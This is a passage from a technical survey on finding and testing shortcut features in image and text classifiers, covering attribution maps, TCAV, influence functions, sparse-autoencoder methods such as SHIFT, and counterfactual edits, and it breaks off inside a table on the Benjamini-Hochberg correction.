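In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in a training set against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier could tell the two backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, and attribution maps correctly highlighted the backgrounds. They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a model for sale. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, compared with 3 or 4 for a normal model. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

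A later study by some of the same researchers tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognize dog breeds. They planted one of three signals in a single class of the training images: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of children in the pre-puberty category.

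To confirm that a model depended on the signal, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. The spurious score is the probability that the model then switches to the class $j$ that the signal accompanied in training:

$$\Pr\big[f(x\text{ with signal})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big].$$

If adding the tag to 100 such X-rays moves 90 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues classified a model as dependent if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. Because the two groups were so clearly separated, they knew what a good explanation should show.

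They compared maps by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag in hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network.

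| Method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm | Tag highlighted by normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The known-signal measure compares the dependent model's map for a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so a higher value is better. The unknown-signal measure compares the maps of the dependent and normal models for images without the tag. A high value means someone who sees only untagged images is unlikely to notice anything wrong. The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps for tagged images, where a high value means the normal model looks dependent too. The last column compares the normal model's map with the ideal map for the dependent one.

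When an image contained the tag, the maps highlighted it reasonably well, but they also highlighted it for models that ignored it. With integrated gradients, similarity to the ideal map was 0.67 for the model that depended on the tag and 0.46 for the normal model. Blur was much harder to detect. For the hand X-rays, similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.21 even when the images were blurred.

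Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a tag that nobody suspects. The unknown-signal column supports this less than it may seem to, because the similarity is below 0.4 for three of the four methods, so the two models' maps differ. But someone checking a model before deployment has no normal version to compare it with. Two normal networks might also differ this much, and a difference doesn't identify the tag as its cause.

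### Concepts and training examples

The study also tested two kinds of explanation that don't produce a map of the input. TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", measures whether a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. To test the tag, one collects images with and without it and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in some layer. The classifier's weights form a vector $v$ that points from "no tag" toward "tag". The model's sensitivity to the concept for a given image is

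$$\nabla_h F(h)\cdot v,$$

where $h$ stands for the image's activations. If this is positive, moving the activations toward "tag" raises the score for the class. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which it is positive.

TCAV detected dependence on the tag and the stripes, but not on blur, when the researchers tested those concepts, and it did not wrongly flag normal models. But when they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores did not distinguish a dependent model from a normal one, so the user has to think of testing for the tag. Adebayo and colleagues also tried ACE, which finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they examined and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

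Influence functions explain a prediction by pointing to training examples. They estimate how much the loss $\ell$ on a test input $x_t$ would change if a training example $x_i$ counted for slightly more:

$$I(x_t,x_i)=-\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If most of the influential training examples for a tagged test image are also tagged, the model may rely on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern, but seeing it requires knowing to choose a tagged test image. A common quality measure, the share of influential examples from the correct class, even improved for models that relied on the spurious feature, which could give users false confidence.

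*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) suggests a way to find a spurious feature that is missing from the test image, by tracing influence to individual pixels of the training images. In one experiment, a red patch accompanied sheep in training, and the model mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. An ordinary attribution map highlighted the sheep, which did not explain the mistake. The most influential training image was another sheep, and the map over that image highlighted the red patch. This method addresses the case of the untreated pneumothorax patient, whose X-ray has no drain to highlight, although a planted red patch is much easier to recognize than most shortcuts.

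### What users concluded

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge a dog-breed classifier. They told some participants, but not others, about possible spurious signals. Participants used the 2020 study's five-point scale to say whether they would recommend deploying the model. The table shows median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Dependent model, uninformed | Dependent model, informed |
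|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the dependent model with any method. The explanations made them more doubtful, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, but influence functions had the same effect on ratings of the normal model. Among informed participants, only those who used TCAV rejected the dependent model. Explanations can also make people too trusting. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) used a crowdsourced experiment to test whether adding "trust junk" to explanations could persuade users that a biased model was fair and useful, and its title indicates that it could.

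The measurements and the user study support using attribution maps to check for a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, preferably along with an edit that removes the shortcut. They give little reason to expect that looking at maps will reveal an unknown one. However, Adebayo and colleagues studied only image models, and each signal they planted accompanied a single class. They also didn't test clustering, which revealed the unsuspected airplane padding.

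The attribution methods they tested are also fairly old. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradient-based maps only weakly reflect how a model decides. It favors methods that divide an image into regions and search for a small set that restores the model's confidence when the rest is hidden. These methods could reduce false alarms, since a watermark that the model ignores should not restore its confidence. However, they can't select a feature that is absent from the image, such as a drain.

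### Comparing maps across models

Some recent methods look for patterns across many maps and compare the audited model with others. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which requires three models. In an experiment on CelebA, the audited model predicted blond hair and might rely on gender. A baseline model also predicted blond hair but was trained on data where gender and hair color were roughly unrelated. An attribute model predicted gender.

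OSCAR divides each image into regions, ranks them by their average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. This gives one ranking of regions per model. It then measures how similar the audited model's ranking is to the attribute model's, beyond what their similarity to the baseline explains. Writing $r_{TA}$, $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ for the correlations among the audited model ($T$), the attribute model ($A$) and the baseline ($B$), this partial correlation is

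$$\rho=\frac{r_{TA}-r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}.$$

If the audited and attribute models each correlate at 0.5 with the baseline and at 0.25 with each other, $\rho$ is 0 because the baseline explains all of their similarity. If they instead correlate at 0.8 with each other, $\rho$ is 0.73, which suggests that the audited model uses regions associated with gender.

The partial correlation on CelebA was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the network and the regions, when the 10,000 training images included only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. The correlation fell as the researchers added more of these minority examples. Gender stayed almost as easy to read from the network's activations throughout, so the measure seems to reflect more than whether the network represents gender.

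Achara and colleagues also used the results to weaken suspicious regions inside the network and strengthen relevant ones. For one CelebA model, this raised worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while moving the same weights to the wrong places left it at about 21%. This is good evidence that the regions mattered to that model. The gains were much smaller on chest X-rays, and worst-group accuracy fell slightly for one network.

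Comparing the audited model with a baseline partly answers the criticism about false alarms, because a watermark that stands out in every model's map should largely cancel out. However, Achara and colleagues did not test OSCAR on a conspicuous feature that the audited model ignored. OSCAR does not solve the problem of unknown signals, because someone has to name the attribute and label it in enough images to train the attribute model and balance the baseline's data. Those labels could instead be used to measure worst-group accuracy directly. OSCAR's main contribution is to show where in the image the shortcut may be, even when people can't see it, as with signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan. This requires images to be roughly aligned, so that the same region shows the same part of the face or body.

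A single ranking for the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the comparison for each image and clusters the results into "shortcut groups". In one CelebA group, the model misclassified nine of the ten most typical images, of which nine showed men and eight showed blond people. The researchers also used half of the test images to estimate each group's error rate, then ranked the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained substantially more than 20% of the errors.

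Hiding the highlighted regions gave mixed results. On chest X-rays, covering the eighth of each image that had the strongest shortcut scores narrowed one model's accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 11.8 points, compared with 2.1 for random regions. On Waterbirds, the same procedure widened another model's gap by 4.1 points, possibly because most of the background remained visible. A model also doesn't always use the regions with high scores, because two models can agree by both giving a region unusually little weight.

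Shortcut groups need the same three models and labeled attribute as OSCAR. Achara, Manickam and colleagues suggest using slice discovery to propose attributes and then testing them one at a time, so the slicing method would have to find any unknown shortcuts. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) needs no attribute labels because it scores concepts found inside the network instead of regions of the image.

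## Finding shortcuts among a network's internal features

Grouping a classifier's errors can't reveal that it relies on chest drains if every available X-ray shows both pneumothorax and a drain, or neither. But a classifier that relies on drains must represent them in its activations, where a researcher can look for them directly. An internal feature that is active whenever a drain is present and raises the pneumothorax score is evidence of a shortcut, even if every prediction is correct.

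A network can encode a feature without using it. A feature is decodable if one can predict it from the network's activations, usually by training a simple classifier on them. It is used if changing it changes the output. For example, suppose a network's last hidden layer holds two numbers, $a$ for the shadow on the lung and $d$ for the drain. If the final score is $F=2a+0d$, the drain is perfectly decodable, but the network doesn't use it. A search for shortcuts among internal features therefore also needs evidence of use, such as the weight a feature receives or the effect of deleting it.

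### Judging neurons by their top images

Singla and Feizi's Salient ImageNet applied this idea to the neurons of an image classifier, covering 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended it to all 1,000. The method starts from a network that has practiced on images altered to fool it. This adversarial training makes the network's gradients line up better with what people see, so heatmaps based on them are easier to interpret. The remaining steps are:

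1. For each class, select the five neurons in the last hidden layer that contribute most to the class score on average. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight in the final layer.
2. Show people the five images of the class that activate the neuron most. Alongside these, show heatmaps of the responsible regions and copies of the images altered to activate the neuron even more.
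3. Have them label the neuron as core or spurious for that class.

The label depends on the class. One neuron responded to flowers, which made it core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies.

People judged 5,000 class-neuron pairs and marked 630 as spurious, across 357 classes. This took far less work than labeling features in more than a million training images. Moayeri and colleagues also checked whether each neuron responded to the same thing beyond its top five images. For 95.3% of the pairs, the heatmaps highlighted the same cue among the 20% of the class's images that activated the neuron most.

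The spurious neurons then provide a ranking of the images in each class. Let $r_i(x)$ be the activation of neuron $i$ on image $x$, and let $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ be its mean and standard deviation over class $c$. If $S(c)$ is the set of neurons marked as spurious for the class, the spuriosity of an image is

$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}.$$

For example, if a class has two spurious neurons and an image activates one of them two standard deviations above its mean and the other at its mean, the image's spuriosity is 1. High-ranked images of otters show water, and low-ranked ones show land.

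Moayeri and colleagues measured reliance by comparing a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images of each class. Computing this difference, the "spurious gap", requires only the model's predictions, so they could do it for 89 models. All of them were 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate on the low-ranked images. Retraining the final layer of five models on the 100 lowest-ranked training images per class reduced the gap to below 5 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on randomly chosen images did not close the gap.

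With ten images at each end, the gap for one class and one model is very noisy. If accuracy is 80% at both ends, the standard error is about 18 points, although averaging over 357 classes reduces it to about 1. The gaps for individual classes had an average correlation of 0.69 between models, and Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than how a model learns from them. However, they tested every model on the same 20 images per class, so images that are hard for some other reason, such as a wrong label, would also make the gaps agree.

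The gap was negative in 15.7% of the classes. For instance, models were 54.2 points less accurate on the highest-ranked images of car wheels, because the spurious cue was the body of the car and models tend to classify an image of a whole car as "car". A model can therefore rely on a cue even when the gap is small or negative.

The method can also work without new adversarial training. On Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues kept the neurons of a network trained on ImageNet, fitted only a new final layer, and found neurons that responded to the background. The waterbird images that activated these neurons least showed the birds on land. If the collection had contained no waterbirds on land, people could still have recognized the background neurons, but they could not have measured the gap because the bottom of the ranking would have had no such images.

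### Directions shared between classes

A shortcut may be spread over many neurons, none of which responds to anything a person would recognize. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches for directions in activation space rather than individual neurons, and nobody has to name the directions it finds. If a model classifies both a waterbird and a landbird as "waterbird", the two images presumably share something that the model associates with waterbirds, such as a lake.

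Let $v$ be an image's activations, $h$ the final layer and $\hat y$ the model's prediction. The method learns a matrix $A$ with $K$ columns, each of which is a direction. The projection $P_Av=A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top v$ keeps only the part of $v$ that lies along these directions. For examples that the model classifies as $\hat y$, rightly or wrongly, the method minimizes the average of

$$\ell\big(h(P_Av),\hat y\big)+\eta\,\lVert P_Av-v\rVert^2.$$

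The first term is small if the final layer makes the same prediction from the projection alone. The second keeps the projection close to the original activations. ShortcutProbe then retrains the final layer to minimize $\lambda L_{\text{ori}}/L_{\text{spu}}$, where $L_{\text{ori}}$ is the loss on the full activations and $L_{\text{spu}}$ is the loss on the projections. This favors a layer that predicts correctly from the full activations but incorrectly from the suspected shortcut alone.

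The table shows worst-group accuracy. None of the methods used group labels, and the last column gives the best of three other repair methods.

| Dataset | Standard training | ShortcutProbe | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.8% | 90.3% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 83.4% | 77.8% |
| CheXpert | 22.0% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| MNLI | 67.0% | 74.3% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments | 58.5% | 79.9% | 76.6% |

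These results are good for repair but weak evidence that the directions represent spurious features. On CheXpert, even random directions worked better than leaving out $L_{\text{spu}}$. The definition of a shortcut is also very permissive. If the $K$ directions include the final layer's weight vectors, projecting onto them leaves every class score unchanged. Every pair of images with the same prediction then meets the definition, whether the model relies on the lake or the bird. Two directions are enough for this in a two-class task.

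ShortcutProbe also needs images that the model misclassifies. When Zheng and colleagues applied it to the Waterbirds training images, all of which the model classified correctly, worst-group accuracy hardly improved. It would probably not help with the X-ray classifier that is never given an image of a drain without pneumothorax.

### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

Individual neurons in language models are particularly hard to judge, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

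$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Training penalizes both this error and the total activity, which leaves most $f_i(x)$ at zero. Many of the features respond to one recognizable thing, such as female pronouns.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these features to repair a classifier whose training data contained no minority examples. The classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, was trained to tell professors from nurses using biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, but all the professors were male and all the nurses were female. Before the repair, it was tested on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. It identified the profession correctly in 61.9% of cases,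 but it answered "professor" for men and "nurse" for women in 87.4%. That works out to about 99% accuracy on male professors and female nurses and about 25% on female professors and male nurses, so a test set drawn like the training data would have shown almost no errors.

Their procedure, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each autoencoder feature affects the classifier's loss, and keep the most influential ones.
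2. Have a person judge whether each of these features is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features, which means setting their activations to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

Measuring the effect of every feature exactly would require running the network again for each one. The simplest shortcut is to multiply the activation by a gradient. If $m$ is the loss, ablating feature $i$ changes it by roughly

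$$-f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

Ablating a feature with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3 would raise the loss by about 0.6. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate estimate based on integrated gradients, which left 67 features. To interpret each feature, they read passages from a general text collection that strongly activated it, and checked which words became more or less likely when it was ablated. They judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women.

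The table gives results on the balanced test set. An answer that matches gender 50% of the time is unrelated to it.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
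| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labeled biographies of male nurses or female professors. The person who judged the features supplied the information about the task that the data lacked. Using autoencoder features instead of neurons was also important. Marks and colleagues could interpret essentially none of the neurons, and ablating neurons worked much less well even when they used gender labels to choose which ones to ablate.

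The experiment is less convincing evidence that SHIFT can find unknown shortcuts, because Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves and had built the dataset so that gender would be the shortcut. Someone who didn't know this might still get suspicious after seeing dozens of features related to gender, but a subtler shortcut could be harder to recognize.

### Later tests of SHIFT

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the biography experiment on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It also tested concept bottleneck probing, a baseline that needs no sparse autoencoder. This method classifies a text only by how closely the model's representation of it matches a list of concepts.

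| Classifier | 2B, profession | 2B, worst group | 9B, profession | 9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

Ablation alone raised accuracy on profession much less than it had on Pythia, perhaps because the final layer was still fitted to the features that were now zero. Retraining fixed this, even though gender and profession were perfectly correlated in the retraining data. The classifier would probably have returned to using gender if the ablation had left much information about it, so the retrained results suggest that SHIFT found most of the relevant features. But the simpler baseline came close to SHIFT on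 both models, and did slightly better for the worst group on the larger one.

Other researchers have replaced the human judge with labels, so their versions can't find a shortcut that nobody has labeled. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) chose features by their effect on gender predictions in the balanced data. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, turned SHIFT into an automatic score called Spurious Correlation Removal, which uses a classifier trained on the spurious label to help pick features.

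The automatic score also has problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested it on artificial activations whose true features were known. The score ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones, and when many features were ablated at once, better autoencoders tended to score lower. Chanin recommends against using it. This casts doubt on comparisons between autoencoders that rely on the score, but not on the original SHIFT results, which Marks and colleagues measured by the accuracy of the repaired classifier. An attempt to apply a similar test to Waterbirds failed, apparently because the three image models it used did not pick up the correlation with the background, so there was no shortcut to remove (*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, 2026).

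In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) make a more general criticism. They trained simple classifiers on language model activations for 113 tasks and found that using autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage over using the activations directly. They also tried a method close to SHIFT, in which one language model described the eight most informative features for a task and another ranked them by relevance. Dropping the less relevant features raised the AUC on shifted test data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, far less than the shift had lowered it.

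One example shows how a judge can approve a feature that then fails. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the top feature had a relevant-sounding description, "mentions of living rooms". The feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text, because it responded mainly to the English phrase, a limitation the description left out.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text through autoencoder features. One feature that responded mostly to punctuation separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, and they then noticed that the ChatGPT texts ended in a period more often. However, an ordinary classifier trained on the activations was also most active on punctuation when they ran it on other text, so the autoencoder wasn't necessary. The autoencoder's advantage is that it can separate cues that the ordinary classifier combines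 into one direction.

Autoencoders can also search a dataset for correlations before anyone trains a model on it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) look for pairs of features that occur together unusually often despite having largely unrelated descriptions. Their method found planted correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, in 10 texts hidden among 990 others. A language model given the same texts found them only sometimes. In the training data of the language model Tulu-3, the method found that math prompts in a particular format went with the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to produce the phrase in response to that format.

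### Traces that people cannot see

Spuriosity rankings and SHIFT both need a person to recognize what a feature responds to. This is impossible for some of the cues that image models use. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image processing leave in pixels. These traces can correlate with an image's content. In a large collection of captioned photographs, pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. If a neuron responded to such a trace, the images that activated it most would probably seem to have nothing in common.

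Stojnić and colleagues measured decodability and use separately. For decodability, they gave ImageNet images random processing settings, such as different levels of JPEG compression, and trained a linear classifier to predict the settings from a model's activations. For use, they classified each test image by finding the labeled images with the most similar activations, under two conditions. In one, the test image had the same settings as images of its own class, and all other classes had different settings. In the other, it shared its settings with the other classes and differed from its own. The measure of use is the difference in accuracy:

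$$\Delta=\big|A_{\text{own class matches}}-A_{\text{other classes match}}\big|.$$

If accuracy were 75% in the first condition and 65% in the second, $\Delta$ would be 10 points. The image content is the same in both conditions, so a model whose predictions didn't depend on compression would have the same accuracy in both.

To test where this sensitivity comes from, the researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and varied how often the training images followed the assignment. As the correlation grew stronger, decodability and $\Delta$ increased. Accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on those with the same pairing of class and compression. A developer who tested only on data with that pairing would have thought the shortcut was an improvement.

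But a feature can be decodable even if the model doesn't depend on it. After two of the network's five blocks of layers, the JPEG settings were easy to decode from every model, including one trained on the original ImageNet. In deeper layers, they became harder to decode from that model but easier to decode from a model trained with a strong correlation. Examining only the second block would therefore not have shown which model depended on them. When Stojnić and colleagues trained models on photographs whose captions correlated more or less strongly with camera settings, stronger correlations consistently increased $\Delta$, but the results for decodability were less clear.

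These tests require someone to suspect a trace, but the trace doesn't have to be visible. Nobody has to label the photographs by hand, because many image files record the camera settings and anyone can recompress an image. The suspicion may not have to be exact either. Training with a correlation between class and JPEG compression also made resizing and camera make easier to decode, and correcting for compression also reduced sensitivity to other traces.

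## Testing a suspected feature by editing inputs

A keyword, a highlighted region or an internal feature can suggest that a model relies on a cue, but any of them can also appear when it doesn't. For example, attribution maps highlighted watermarks that had not predicted the class in training, and photographs with and without a suspected cue may also differ in how clearly they show the object. A more direct check is to make a counterfactual edit, which changes the cue in an input but not the correct answer, and run the model again. The two versions are otherwise identical, so any difference in the output must come from the edit.

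Let $x$ be an input that contains the suspected feature, $x'$ the edited version without it, and $y$ the label that usually accompanies the feature. The effect of the edit is

$$\Delta p = p(y\mid x')-p(y\mid x).$$

Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a 90% probability of pneumothorax, and 60% after someone digitally removes the chest drain. Then $\Delta p$ is -30 percentage points, and the drain was raising the probability. Edits are especially useful when the data contain no minority examples, which here are X-rays showing pneumothorax without a drain, because removing the drain creates one.

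### From candidate patterns to verified edits

UNMASK, the method that found BERT and RoBERTa relying on different features of the same data, automates the whole process for text. Ravuru and Srivastava tested it mainly on MNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence implies another (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example.
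2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code does what its description promises, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. The program then merges patterns that have similar descriptions and pick out largely the same examples.
3. Statistical tests keep the patterns that correlate with a label, first in one part of the data and then in a held-out part.
4. The program checks whether the model overpredicts that label on examples where the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
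5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the program measures $\Delta p$.

Because the patterns are code, the program applies them to every example in the same way. Qwen3-32B's direct judgments of whether a pattern was present matched the code's results in 93.9% of cases, but in only 84.8% when the pattern combined several conditions. On MNLI, the first two steps produced 625 candidates and reduced them to 172.

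The third step uses Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would produce a table of pattern against label at least as uneven as the observed one if the two were unrelated. A pattern also needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5. One pattern is true if the second sentence contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never", "not" or "don't". The odds ratio of 2.86 quoted earlier for "never" belongs to this wider pattern. The held-out part has about 500 pairs with each label, and the reported percentages imply that the pattern appears in about 158 of the 500 contradictions and 140 of the 1,000 other pairs. The odds of finding it are therefore 158/342 = 0.46 among contradictions and 140/860 = 0.16 elsewhere, which gives a ratio of about 2.8.

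The fourth step looks at pairs that break the correlation, such as the 140 that contain a negation but are not contradictions. If a model calls 15% of these contradictions, but only 6% of the non-contradictions without a negation, it may be using the negation. If the correlation is perfect, no such pairs exist and the comparison is impossible. An optional filter in the third step would probably discard a perfect shortcut before then, because it removes patterns that appear in more than 90% of a label's examples, on the assumption that they define the label. One word-overlap pattern, at 88.5%, fell just below this cutoff. The method as a whole therefore suits data that contains unlabeled minority examples, although the edits themselves don't need such examples.

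In the fifth step, the code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without seeing the expected label. If the edit fails either check, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. The model counts as using a pattern if removing it lowers the associated label's probability by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

### What BERT and RoBERTa used

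The table lists the ten patterns that reached the final steps and describes what each pattern's code checks. The average changes are in percentage points. They seem to be for BERT, since RoBERTa's changes were below 3 points for the three patterns that only BERT used.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average change | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | -15.0 | Yes | Yes |
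| They share over half the words of the shorter one | Entailment | 3.18 | -13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| They share over 40% of all their words | Entailment | 3.08 | -11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | -11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | -7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in exactly one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | -8.6 | Yes | Yes |
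| Absolute words in both sentences, negative ones in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | -10.1 | Yes | No |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | -6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 3.35 | -6.7 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | -7.4 | No | No |

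The nine patterns that BERT used amount to about three shortcuts: word overlap, negation and length. Three of the patterns measure shared words, and most of the others are variations on negation. The number of patterns also depends on a chosen cutoff, because the program keeps only the ten with the highest scores for strength, frequency and precision.

A strong correlation doesn't generally guarantee reliance, but the last pattern's failure is inconclusive evidence of this. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it because the pattern has the highest odds ratio. Only 27 edited pairs were available for the pattern, and the average change was larger than for two patterns that passed. With so few pairs, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The test statistic was -1.64, but the same average and spread over 106 pairs, the number available for the first pattern,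 would have given -3.25, enough to pass.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to film reviews, as a control in which it should find nothing. The patterns it proposed were all words such as "superb" and "awful", which correlate with sentiment because they express it. Five patterns in one dataset and eight in another had enough examples to test. BERT used none of them, and the average changes were only -0.26 and -0.67 points.

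BERT may still use the word "awful" despite this result. The edited review must stay negative, so it has to keep or add other negative wording, which BERT can use instead. The test measures whether a pattern affects the prediction beyond the meaning it carries, as a shortcut would. The control also shows that rewriting a text doesn't necessarily change a prediction by several points, though Ravuru and Srivastava ran it on only one trained model.

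### Whether the edits preserved the label

A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, 50 from MNLI and 50 from CivilComments. The edits left the correct label unchanged in 94 cases and properly removed the pattern in 98. Five of the six edits that changed the label were from MNLI. These were borderline cases, such as replacing "never" with "rarely", which weakens a contradiction. Five failures in 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3% to 22%.

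Even a 10% failure rate could matter. Suppose one edit in ten turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a model that uses no shortcut correctly lowers the probability of "contradiction" by 60 points for those pairs. The average change across all pairs is then -6 points, close to the smallest effects in the table.

Both models received the same edits. RoBERTa is more accurate on MNLI, so its predictions should change at least as much as BERT's when an edit changes the correct label. RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed for the three patterns that only BERT used, so altered labels are unlikely to explain BERT's response to those patterns. Altered labels could explain part of the effect for patterns that affected both models, but the drops of 11 to 15 points would require many more label-changing edits than the reviewer found.

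### Testing many patterns at once

A search that tests enough patterns will find some correlations by chance. In one set of human preferences between pairs of responses, UNMASK tested 95 patterns against two labels, "chosen" and "rejected". At the 5% level, these 190 tests would produce an average of 9.5 false findings if none of the patterns mattered. A two-sided test gives the same p-value for both labels, so these would be about five patterns, each counted twice. If the 95 patterns were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be over 99%. After correcting for multiple testing, UNMASK reported no significant correlations.

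The correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. If $R$ is the number of reported findings and $V$ the number of false ones among them, the rate is

$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg rule sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha.$$

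It then accepts the first $k$ findings. Here are eight p-values with $\alpha=0.05$:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Below threshold | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.01250 | Yes | Yes |
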